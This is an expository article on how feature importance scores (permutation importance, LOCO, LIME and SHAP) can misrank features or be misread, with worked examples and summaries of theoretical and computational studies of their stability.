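# How misreported feature importance can mislead decisions and research, and whether reporting uncertainty helps

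## What feature importance scores measure and what readers take them to say

A feature importance score measures how much a machine-learning model relied on one of its inputs, or features, such as a patient's age, an applicant's income or the activity of a gene. Software computes a score for every feature, ranks the features by score, and usually draws the ranking as a bar chart. People use these charts because the most accurate models, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, are often too complicated to interpret directly.

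A doctor whose model predicts a disease from a panel of biomarkers might use such a chart to see which ones matter. A lender whose model estimates the risk of default might use it to tell a refused applicant what counted against them. A geneticist whose model uses the activity of a thousand genes to predict how leukaemia samples respond to a drug might use it to choose genes to study in the laboratory, where only a few can be followed up. The order of the bars matters more to these readers than their exact length. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) note that a scientist who models genetic disease risk will pick the top-scoring genes for further study, whatever their scores.

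The order of the features depends on the method, though. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes an imagined doctor who runs two standard methods on one model. One ranks cholesterol first and the other ranks blood pressure first. Both calculations are correct. The rankings differ because the methods measure different things, but the chart doesn't show this.

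### Local and global scores

A local score explains one prediction, such as a loan refusal, while a global score summarises the model over many cases. The two can differ sharply. A past bankruptcy may decide the outcome for the few applicants who have one but still rank low globally, because most applicants have none. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that features that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

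Scores also differ in what they measure. Some divide the model's output among the features, whether or not that output is correct. Others measure how much accuracy the model would lose without a feature, which requires knowing the true outcomes. If a model's predictions are confident but useless, its features can have large scores of the first kind but small scores of the second, because the model has little accuracy to lose.

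### Permutation importance and LOCO

Permutation importance is a global measure of accuracy. The analyst takes a finished model and a table of cases with known outcomes, and records the model's average error, or loss. Then the analyst shuffles one column, so that each case receives some other case's value for that feature, and records the error again:

importance of feature j = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss with the data intact

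In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, and call the ratio "model reliance". If shuffling raises the loss from 10 to 20, the difference is 10 and the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature.

LOCO stands for "leave one covariate out", covariate being a statistician's word for feature. Jing Lei and colleagues introduced it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). Here the analyst deletes the column altogether, trains a second model without it, and compares the errors of the two models on fresh cases. For one fresh case with outcome Y and features X, the score is

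Δj = |Y − prediction without feature j| − |Y − prediction with all features|

The Δj for a single case is a local measure, and the mean or median over many cases is a global one. One demonstration used 200 observations of 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. The lasso, a regression method that discards most variables, first narrowed the 500 to 17. The LOCO scores of the five relevant variables were well above zero, while those of the other 12 were close to zero.

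Shuffling a feature and deleting it can produce very different importance scores when features overlap. Suppose two blood tests measure nearly the same thing, and the model uses test A but not test B. If the analyst shuffles A, the model still relies on that column, which is now noise, and its error rises sharply. If the analyst deletes A and retrains, the new model uses B instead, and the error barely changes. Test A therefore ranks near the top by permutation importance and near the bottom by LOCO.

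Two feature importance methods can rank the same model's features differently, even on ordinary data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on 731 days of bicycle rentals. The model explained 90% of the variation on test data. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six features, but in different orders.

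### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, produces local scores. It fits a simple model around one prediction and reads the importance of each feature from the simple model's coefficients. The software first makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text at random, and runs each copy through the original model. It then gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original case, and fits a linear model to the results. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

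Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, the sum runs over the altered copies z, π(z) is the closeness weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty caps the number of features in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and can compare that with medical knowledge.

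The weights apply only near the case being explained. If the original model is strongly nonlinear even there, no linear approximation will represent it accurately. The analyst must also choose how large an area around the case to use, and the method does not determine a single correct size.

### The Shapley value, worked through

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among players in a cooperative game. For a prediction, the players are the features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known, minus its output when none are known. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to v when it joins the known features, averaged over every order in which the features could join.

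Take two features, A and B. With neither known, v is 0. With A alone it is 10, with B alone it is 4, and with both it is 20. Only two orders are possible:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 10 |
| B, then A | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

The scores are 13 and 7, and they sum to 20, the whole amount to explain. A and B are worth 14 separately and 20 together, and the averaging splits the extra 6 evenly between them. With d features the same calculation reads

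φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Much of the method's prestige comes from a uniqueness theorem. Shapley showed that only this formula meets four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) extended the idea to a class of explanation methods that includes LIME, and introduced SHAP, the family of methods that most people now use to compute such scores. SHAP scores are local, but analysts often rank features globally by averaging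 the scores' absolute values over many cases.

The theorem determines how to divide v among the features, but not which v to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the choice of v is often the most consequential one an analyst makes. The formula also needs v for every subset of features. With 20 features there are over a million subsets, so software usually samples some of them and estimates the rest.

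### The choice of baseline

To compute v, the software needs the model's output when a feature is absent. Most models cannot accept a missing value, so the software substitutes another, called the baseline or background. Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking of features.

The model 3·x1 + 2·x2 outputs 22 for a case with the values (4, 5). Because the model adds its terms, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value in the case and its baseline value. With a baseline of (0, 0), the first feature scores 3 × 4 = 12 and the second scores 2 × 5 = 10. With a baseline of (3, 1), the first scores 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 and the second scores 2 × (5 − 1) = 8. Changing only the baseline therefore reverses the ranking. Both pairs of scores correctly add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output at the baseline, since 12 + 10 = 22 − 0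 and 3 + 8 = 22 − 11.

When a model multiplies its features, changing the baseline can shift all the credit to one feature. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because only that feature has changed from the baseline.

A Shapley score always explains a difference. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) phrases the usual question as why the model gave this output rather than its average output. A refused loan applicant may well have a different comparison in mind, such as with applicants who were approved. The paper adds that the average output may not correspond to any realistic case.

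Analysts using SHAP usually replace missing feature values with many values from the data and average the results, rather than using a single fixed baseline. They draw these values in two main ways. The marginal (or interventional) approach ignores the known values, so it can produce impossible cases. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, the substituted values will almost never preserve that relationship, and the scores will partly reflect the model's output on kinds of inputs that were absent from its training data. The conditional (or observational) approach draws only values that plausibly go with the known ones. This avoids impossible cases but can assign importance to features the model does not use.

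Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the second effect in American health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. Body mass index scored zero under the marginal approach but received some of the importance under the conditional approach, because it correlates with features the model uses. Other variants exist, and Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in what stands in for an absent feature.

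### Three claims that readers draw from a ranking

A reader who sees income at the top of a feature importance chart may conclude that the model used income more than any other feature, that income is the best predictor of default in the data, or that a change in income would change whether people default. The first claim is about the model, the second about prediction and the third about cause. They need different evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

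Most of these methods come closest to supporting the claim about the model, which is also the claim the lender needs. If the bank's model refused the applicant, the explanation should describe that model, including its quirks. Scores can be very useful for this. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Those words have nothing to do with atheism, but finding that the classifier relied on them showed that it was not fit for use.

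For the lender's case, Chen and colleagues trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then reset the features to their average values one at a time, starting from the top of each list. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result is close to guaranteed for a linear model, since the marginal score equals the change from resetting the feature. But it does show that an applicant who follows the conditional ranking may work on features that the model doesn't use.

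Even a correct claim about the model can easily lead to bad advice. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around an average of 0. A person with x = 1 gets the maximum output of 2, and the Shapley value of x is +2. Raising x any further would lower the output, though a reader might take the positive score and the above-average x as a reason to raise it.

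The claim about prediction is about the data, and the model is only a tool for studying them. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker carries information about the disease by itself, or whether it adds any once all the other biomarkers are known. The answer to the second question determines whether the test is worth ordering. A near-copy of an informative biomarker is informative by itself but adds little or nothing once the original is known. Two features can also each be useless alone but predict the outcome perfectly together. According to Ewald and colleagues, no single score can give insight into more than one kind of association. Under suitable assumptions, LOCO detects what a feature adds to the others. Permutation importance relates to what a feature carries alone, but only if the features meet independence conditions that real data rarely satisfy.

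One of their simulations shows that a model can use features that have no predictive value. It included two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome. A linear model explained over 99% of the variation in the outcome, and its terms included 0.36 times the first of these features minus 0.36 times the second. On intact data the two terms cancel, so they have almost no effect on the predictions. Shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation and raises the error, so permutation importance marks both as relevant. The model did use them, in a sense, but they don't help predict the outcome. Body mass index in the health survey is the opposite case, because it carries information about the other risk factors but the model did not use it.

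The geneticist also needs at least the claim about prediction. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then checked how many of the 40 ranked near the top of each list. The conditional ranking did better, the reverse of the loan result. The lasso model had picked one gene somewhat arbitrarily from each group of correlated genes, and the conditional scores spread the credit back over the group. They conclude that the right treatment of absent features depends on the purpose, and the two experiments together support this well.

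The geneticist usually hopes for a causal claim, that switching a gene off would change the response. In the simulation, the 40 genes were causes by construction and no hidden influence acted on both the genes and the response, but neither condition is guaranteed in real data. For example, a biomarker that the disease raises can be an excellent predictor, yet a drug that lowers it may leave the patient just as ill. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, a group that includes some of SHAP's developers, warns against the tempting assumption that SHAP identifies what decision makers should manipulate to change outcomes. Most attribution methods measure associations, as Sarpong and Commey note. These associations can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which analysts rarely state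 and which rarely hold.

### Where errors enter

Researchers collect data, train a model on it, compute feature importance scores from the model, and report the scores in a chart or a sentence, which a reader then interprets to make a decision. Errors can arise at any of these steps.

The data may contain a signal that will not exist when the model is used. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A good importance score would rank that number near the top, and an alert reader would spot the problem. If the misleading signal came from a medically plausible variable instead, it would look like a discovery.

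A feature importance score describes one model, which may be poor or may be one of many that are equally good. *Permutation feature importance*, a section of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one. Fisher and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all the models in a given class whose loss is within a small margin of a reference model's. Even when the models in that set are accurate, two analysts can each pick one, report its top feature correctly, and disagree.

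A score may not measure what the analyst wanted, because it depends on the method, the baseline and even the list of features. Suppose someone adds C, an exact copy of B, to the worked example above. Under the derivation in Kumar and colleagues, which uses conditional values, A now scores 14, and B and C score 3 each. B has gone from more than half of A's score to less than a quarter of it, although the data contain the same information as before. SHAP and LIME also usually rely on random sampling, and Goldwasser and Hooker point out that running the same procedure again can produce a different set of top features.

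A chart or sentence reporting importance scores leaves out most of this. It may list five features out of fifty and omit the baseline and the method. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist so that papers report the assumptions with the ranking. An author's choice of verb can also change the claim. Under the same chart, an author can write "the model relied most on income," which is a claim about the model, or "income drives default," which is a claim about cause.

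Finally, readers may misunderstand a correct chart or trust a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson at a company where managers judged a model useful because some of its top features matched their business intuition. Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found this pattern in 3,735 case reviews, mostly of the kind that fraud and credit analysts do. They regard it as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

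Researchers have studied these links with different kinds of evidence, each of which covers only some of them. A mathematical proof can establish that a score must sometimes misrank features under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. Computational tests can measure how often problems occur, either by rerunning an analysis or by simulating data in which the truth is known, but the results apply only to the datasets and models tested. Reviews of published papers show which claims researchers make from their rankings, but cannot by themselves establish that a given claim is false.

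Legal documents and case analyses show where a ranking is used officially, for instance to give the reasons for refusing credit. They rarely contain the model, so an outsider can seldom check whether the reasons were correct. Experiments with people are the most direct way to learn whether a wrong or misread score changes a decision, but the participants often face simplified tasks with little at stake. Statistical methods that put an interval around a score or a rank can measure how much the result would vary with another sample or another run. The interval can be very narrow even when the score doesn't measure what the reader needs to know, for example because it relies on a comparison with an irrelevant baseline.

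## Mathematical results: when a score must rank features wrongly

A feature importance score can rank features wrongly even when the software calculates it exactly. Researchers have proved that this can happen when a feature has no power to change a prediction, when two features carry the same information, and when a feature helps only by removing noise from another. Collecting more data, drawing more random samples or checking the code will not correct these rankings. Whether each ranking is actually wrong depends on what the reader takes it to mean.

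Kumar and colleagues made the best-known early criticism of this kind in 2020. They found problems with both the marginal and the conditional way of filling in an absent feature, and argued that attempts to fix them add complications, such as the need to know which features cause which.

### An irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one

In *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang say that earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, had studied practical tools that only approximate Shapley values. That is a little unfair, since Kumar and colleagues used exact values in their calculation for a copied feature. Marques-Silva and Huang's new contribution was a strict logical test of whether a feature matters to a prediction.

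The test applies to one prediction for one case. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The smallest set of changes that would alter the prediction never includes a change to an irrelevant feature.

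Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example. A decision tree predicts a number from two features, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. If A is 1, the tree outputs 1 and ignores B. If A is 0, it outputs 3/2 when B is 1 and −1/2 when B is 0. The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1, so the output is 1. Fixing A guarantees that output, but fixing B does not, because the output would be 3/2 if A were 0. A is therefore relevant and B is irrelevant.

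For these SHAP scores, the payoff v in the Shapley formula is the average output over all combinations of feature values that fit the known features, with every combination equally likely. The last column of the table shows whether the known features are sufficient.

| Known features | Average output | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | No |
| A | 1 | Yes |
| B | 5/4 | No |
| A and B | 1 | Yes |

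If A joins first, it adds 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. If it joins after B, it adds 1 − 5/4 = −1/4. Its SHAP score is the average of the two, which is 0. B adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins after A, so its score is 1/4. A bar chart would show B as the only important feature, yet changing B would not change the output.

B is credited here, where A is 1, because the averages include cases where A is 0 and B has a large effect. Marques-Silva and Huang show how far such cases can shift a ranking, using an imaginary college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it is 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status scores 0, the urban household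 scores 0.08 and the field of study scores −0.5. If the 4 and the 7 become 2 and 3, the predictions for honours students stay the same, but honours status scores 0.28 and moves from last place to first.

A's score of exactly zero in the two-feature tree depends on B being 1 in half of all cases. The wrong order holds more widely, because if A and B are independent, B outranks A whenever B is 1 in fewer than three-quarters of cases. If B were 1 in 90% of cases, A would score −0.2 and B 0.05, so A would rank first by absolute size.

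The problem also occurs beyond tiny trees. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four upwards, there is a yes/no function for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute score. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, construct similar examples with continuous outputs, including models whose output cannot jump when an input changes slightly.

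SHAP can reasonably be defended here, because its scores divide up the difference between the output and the average output, and learning that B is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. B's score is correct as a description of how the expected output changes. But it would mislead a refused loan applicant who wants to know what decided the case, because that applicant would change B.

The defence is even stronger for global rankings. Averaging the absolute scores over all four combinations in the tree gives 0.5 for B and 0.25 for A. This order makes sense because B changes the output by 2 whenever A is 0, while A never changes it by more than 1.5. Létoffé and colleagues say in the 2026 overview that the most significant conclusions in publications that build on SHAP ought to be reassessed. But their examples are about single predictions, so they give much less reason to doubt a paper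 that averaged its scores over thousands of cases.

### The repair and its price

The same critics think Shapley's formula is sound and the fault lies in how SHAP handles absent features. To fix this, Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with a test of sufficiency, so that v(S) is 1 if the set S is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the tree, A now adds 1 in either order and B adds nothing, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. They prove that the corrected score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. An irrelevant feature scores zero because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

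They also tried a fix that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on a simplified model that outputs 1 when the original model's prediction matches its prediction for the case being explained, and 0 otherwise. They tested it on 112 cases from six small decision trees used in earlier work on these failures. Ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than some relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version did so in none. The fix isn't guaranteed to prevent misranking, because SHAP can also misrank the features of yes/no models.

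The full repair is hard to compute. For some classes of model, fast algorithms exist for exact SHAP scores, but calculating the corrected scores is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Better programming is unlikely to change this. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on similar scores for database queries, notes that even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classifiers. Any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would reveal which features are relevant, so it must be at least as hard to compute.

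Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, made the corrected scores practical by estimating them. Their program, nuSHAP, draws random orders of the features and checks sufficiency against a sample of cases instead of every possible input. In their tests, they set it to keep each estimate within 0.0015 of the true value with a probability of at least 98.5%. This true value is the corrected score for the sample, which can differ from the score for the model. Suppose the sample for the two-feature tree contains no case with A = 0 and B = 1. Every sampled case with B = 1 then has an output of 1, so B looks sufficient by itself, and A and B score 1/2 each. They acknowledge that a poor sample can produce explanations that don't fully reflect the model.

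The corrected scores also carry less information in some ways. They are never negative, so they cannot show whether an applicant's high income counted for or against them. Sufficiency is also a demanding standard, because a single unrealistic combination of values can break the guarantee. When the output is a number, such as a risk, the analyst must decide how small a change counts as no change.

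In practice the two kinds of score often disagree. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues compares the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap index from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for the iris dataset, which has only four features, and close to 0 for images of handwritten digits. These results are good evidence that the choice of v matters. Létoffé and colleagues treat them as evidence of SHAP's poor quality, but they count against SHAP only for readers who want to know about sufficiency.

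### Two features that carry the same information

Suppose that a lender's records contain the same income in two columns, so that x1 = x2 for every applicant. Consider the model

prediction = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2

The two terms always add up to the applicant's income, so every value of w gives the same predictions, but the importance scores change with w. For an applicant whose income is 10 units above average, the marginal Shapley values are 9 and 1 if w is 0.9, and 1 and 9 if w is 0.1. More data of the same kind would never show which w is better.

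Some other scores avoid the reversal. Conditional Shapley values give each column 5, because knowing one column reveals the other. LOCO gives both columns 0, because a model retrained without one can use its copy. But these ties hide a difference between the models that can matter. If a clerk corrects an error in the first column only, the prediction moves by 90% of the correction under one model and by 10% under the other.

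Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this kind of example into a general theorem. They consider a whole group of models, such as all those that a training procedure might produce, and define three properties that a ranking could have:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the first a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the group.
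- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features.

The theorem assumes only that the group contains one model that scores A above B and another that scores B above A. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say A. A stable ranking must then put A first for every model, including the one that scores B higher. But a ranking faithful to that model must put B first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-verifiable proofs.

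The proof is short because it assumes that two models disagree, and one list cannot agree with both. Caraker and colleagues use a swap to show when models will disagree. Exchanging the roles of features A and B inside any model that scores A above B produces a new model that scores B above A. If A and B are interchangeable in the data, the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one. In the lender's model, for example, exchanging the columns turns w = 0.9 into w = 0.1.

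The swap works only if the two features are interchangeable or nearly so, and strong correlation is not enough to make them so. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Yet Caraker and colleagues found that the two features never changed order between models, because age contributed about three times as much. The paper's subtitle, which says that no ranking can have the three properties "under collinearity", is therefore broader than the theorem.

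Some training methods turn a near-tie into a wide gap. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree splits on A, it uses up much of the signal that A and B share, and later trees gain less by splitting on B. Under idealised assumptions, the model uses A more often than B by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3. In simulations the ratio was only about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula greatly overstates the effect. In a random forest, each tree is trained separately and the gap shrinks with more trees, but even a tiny gap puts one feature above the other on a chart.

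### What giving up each property costs

An analyst who gives up stability explains one model and accepts that a retrained model may rank the features differently. This is the right choice for a refused applicant, because only one model made the decision. Fixing the random seed makes the ranking reproducible, but rerunning it then doesn't show whether another equally good model would give the same ranking. The ranking can mislead readers who want to generalise beyond that model. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker and colleagues report that the order of these two measurements flipped at a rate of 48% across 50 models, close to the 50% expected by chance. A researcher who trained one model and called perimeter more important would have described that model correctly, but could easily have reported the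 opposite after training it again.

Giving up faithfulness means listing the features in the same order for every model, for instance always putting perimeter before area. The reports then all agree, but if two features are interchangeable, any fixed order is wrong for about half of the models. A lender who did this with two income measures would give some applicants a reason that was false for the model used to refuse them.

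The remaining option is to give up completeness and report some pairs as tied, which mathematicians call a partial order. Caraker and colleagues prefer this, and average the SHAP scores of many separately trained models so that interchangeable features end up with similar scores. The ranking then describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the deployed model does. A geneticist who can run only one experiment also has to choose between two tied genes on other grounds. This is inconvenient, but choosing by a single model's ranking would have meant picking more or less at random.

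An analyst can also delete one of the two features and retrain. This removes the conflict but changes the model and possibly its predictions, so it doesn't help explain a decision the old model already made.

### Features that cancel noise

A feature can be useful to a model without having any relationship with the outcome. Suppose that a laboratory instrument measures a biomarker, but its readings drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. A second sensor records only the drift:

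x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

If the outcome depends on the signal alone, the best predictor is x1 − x2, which recovers the signal exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these equations to explain suppressor variables, features that a model uses to remove unwanted variation from other features. The weights in the predictor are 1 and −1, so anyone who judges importance by the size of the weights will conclude that the drift matters as much as the biomarker.

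More sophisticated scores also assign importance to the drift. Suppose that the outcome equals the signal, and that the signal and the noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. Measured by squared error, permutation importance is 4 for the biomarker reading and 2 for the drift, while LOCO importance is 1 and 0.5. Without the drift sensor, the best model predicts half the biomarker reading, with an average squared error of 0.5. Both methods give the drift half as much importance as the biomarker reading, although a doctor could infer nothing about the patient from the drift alone.

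The drift is informative about the true level once the reading is known. If the instrument shows 10, a drift of 8 means the true level is 2, while a drift of 1 means it is 9. Statisticians call this collider bias, where two unrelated causes of the same variable become related among cases in which that variable has a given value. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

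Some researchers regard a high score for a suppressor as an error. Wilming and colleagues, cited in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that popular methods often fail this test, even with linear models. A researcher looking for causes has good reason to want such a test, because a suppressor's score can be misread. The drift has a negative weight, so a high drift lowers the predicted outcome, and a careless reader could think it protects patients.

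The score is still correct as a description of the model, though, because the model does use the drift. Clark and colleagues themselves write that optimal models must use suppressors to remove noise from informative features. A hospital manager deciding whether to keep paying for the second sensor would be right to take the drift's high score seriously, since predictions get worse without that sensor. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, by contrast, the model used two nearly identical features that had no predictive value even together. It makes sense to call the drift's score a false positive only if the reader was told that high-scoring features are related to the outcome by themselves.

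That promise would also exclude features worth finding. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of all people. Neither gene is associated with the disease by itself, but together they determine it. A rule that gave zero to every feature with no individual association would discard both genes along with the drift. *cc-Shapley* makes the same objection to scoring each feature separately, and argues that measuring the importance of features in combination requires causal knowledge. In these examples, the researcher would need to know that the second sensor records an instrument fault and that the genes affect the disease.

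### How often the conditions arise

Marques-Silva and Huang tried to measure how often SHAP scores misrank features by checking all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. They listed ways SHAP scores could mislead, one of which occurred in 1.9% of the functions and another in more than 99%. The most extreme pattern, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, never occurred. These percentages are a poor guide to how often a hospital or a bank would meet the problem, because they treat all functions as equally likely, and a model trained on real data is far from a random choice among them.

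Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the datasets, the importance ranking of at least one such pair flipped in more than 10% of the models. The premise of their theorem is therefore common in practice, at least for this kind of model. But a dataset counts if it has just one unstable pair, and a dataset with many features has many chances to contain one. Among datasets with 20 or more features, 40 out of 43 did. Some of these pairs may also be near the bottom of the ranking, where a change of order would not matter.

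An experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that the suppressor mechanism can be mathematically certain and still have little influence on the scores people see. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which carried a translucent watermark. In the first version of the data, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to identify the animal. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal but could act as a suppressor. The third had no watermarks during training. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. Their score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

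Five attribution methods largely failed to reflect this difference. All of them gave the watermark high importance whenever it was visible in the test image, even for networks trained on images without one. Whether the watermark was visible explained more than 45% of the variation in its importance, while its relationship with the animal during training explained at most 3%. The methods seemed to respond mainly to sharp edges and bright areas, which none of the three theoretical results predicts. The study used images, so its findings may not apply to tables of patient or loan records.

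It is even harder to show harm with a proof, because someone would have to act on the misplaced feature and do worse than they would have with a better ranking. The college with the honours students is imaginary, and Caraker and colleagues used simulated applications to estimate how often refused borrowers would receive a different main reason if the model were retrained.

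## Computational tests: how often the ranking changes when the analysis is repeated

Researchers can find out how fragile a ranking is by repeating the analysis with one thing changed and comparing the results. They don't need to know the true ranking, which is rarely available for real data. Six things can change between two runs:

- the random samples that methods such as SHAP and LIME draw to estimate their scores
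- the test cases from which the analyst computes the scores
- the training cases
- the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training
- the type of model, such as a linear model or a neural network
- the importance method

New random samples or test cases do not change the model, but new training cases, a new seed or a new type of model can.

### How to measure agreement

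Suppose one run ranks five features A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. How well the two rankings agree depends on the measure.

| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading feature | Compares first place only | Different |
| Jaccard similarity, top three | Features in both top threes, divided by features in either | 1 |
| Average overlap, top three | Shared fraction of the top one, top two and top three, averaged | 0.67 |
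| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in opposite orders, divided by all pairs | 0.6 |
| Spearman's correlation | Correlation between the features' positions | 0.8 |

Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of features in the two rankings. Five features form ten pairs. Eight are in the same order in both rankings and two (A and B, D and E) are reversed, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both tau and Spearman's correlation are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A geneticist who will follow up the top three genes can ignore these swaps, because the same three features are at the top of both rankings. The swap of A and B does matter to a lender who reports only the main reason for a refusal, because it changes which reason is reported.

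Two long rankings can be strongly correlated even when their top features differ. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether medical shipments went by air or by surface. Correlations between the models' SHAP rankings of 47 features ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, largely because most features had little importance in every model. The average Jaccard similarity of their top-five lists was only 0.44, which is about what two lists would have if they shared three of their five features.

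A model can also have a less stable full ranking than another model but more stable top features. When Balfaqih and Arief retrained each model 20 times, logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92. The two tree-based models averaged only 0.76 to 0.79 because their many unimportant features kept changing places, but their top fives were the most stable.

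### Repeating the calculation on one model

SHAP can rank a different feature first when it is rerun on the same prediction by the same model. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it five times per case, drawing a new background of 100 cases each time. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers' records, the top feature for one type of neural network differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better way of choosing the background reduced this to 32.0%.

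These figures are for an especially unstable combination of model and data. With the same type of network on two much smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% to 97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when several features have nearly equal scores, small changes in the scores can reorder them. This would also explain why the runs looked stable when they measured the distance between the scores instead of comparing the rankings. Explanations were not reliably stable even when the model's predictions were confident.

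LIME's rankings also vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact numbers, such as ages, with a few broad bands. This barely changed LIME's rankings when the random seed stayed the same, with correlations of at least 0.986. Running LIME twice on unchanged data with different seeds gave a lower correlation of 0.944.

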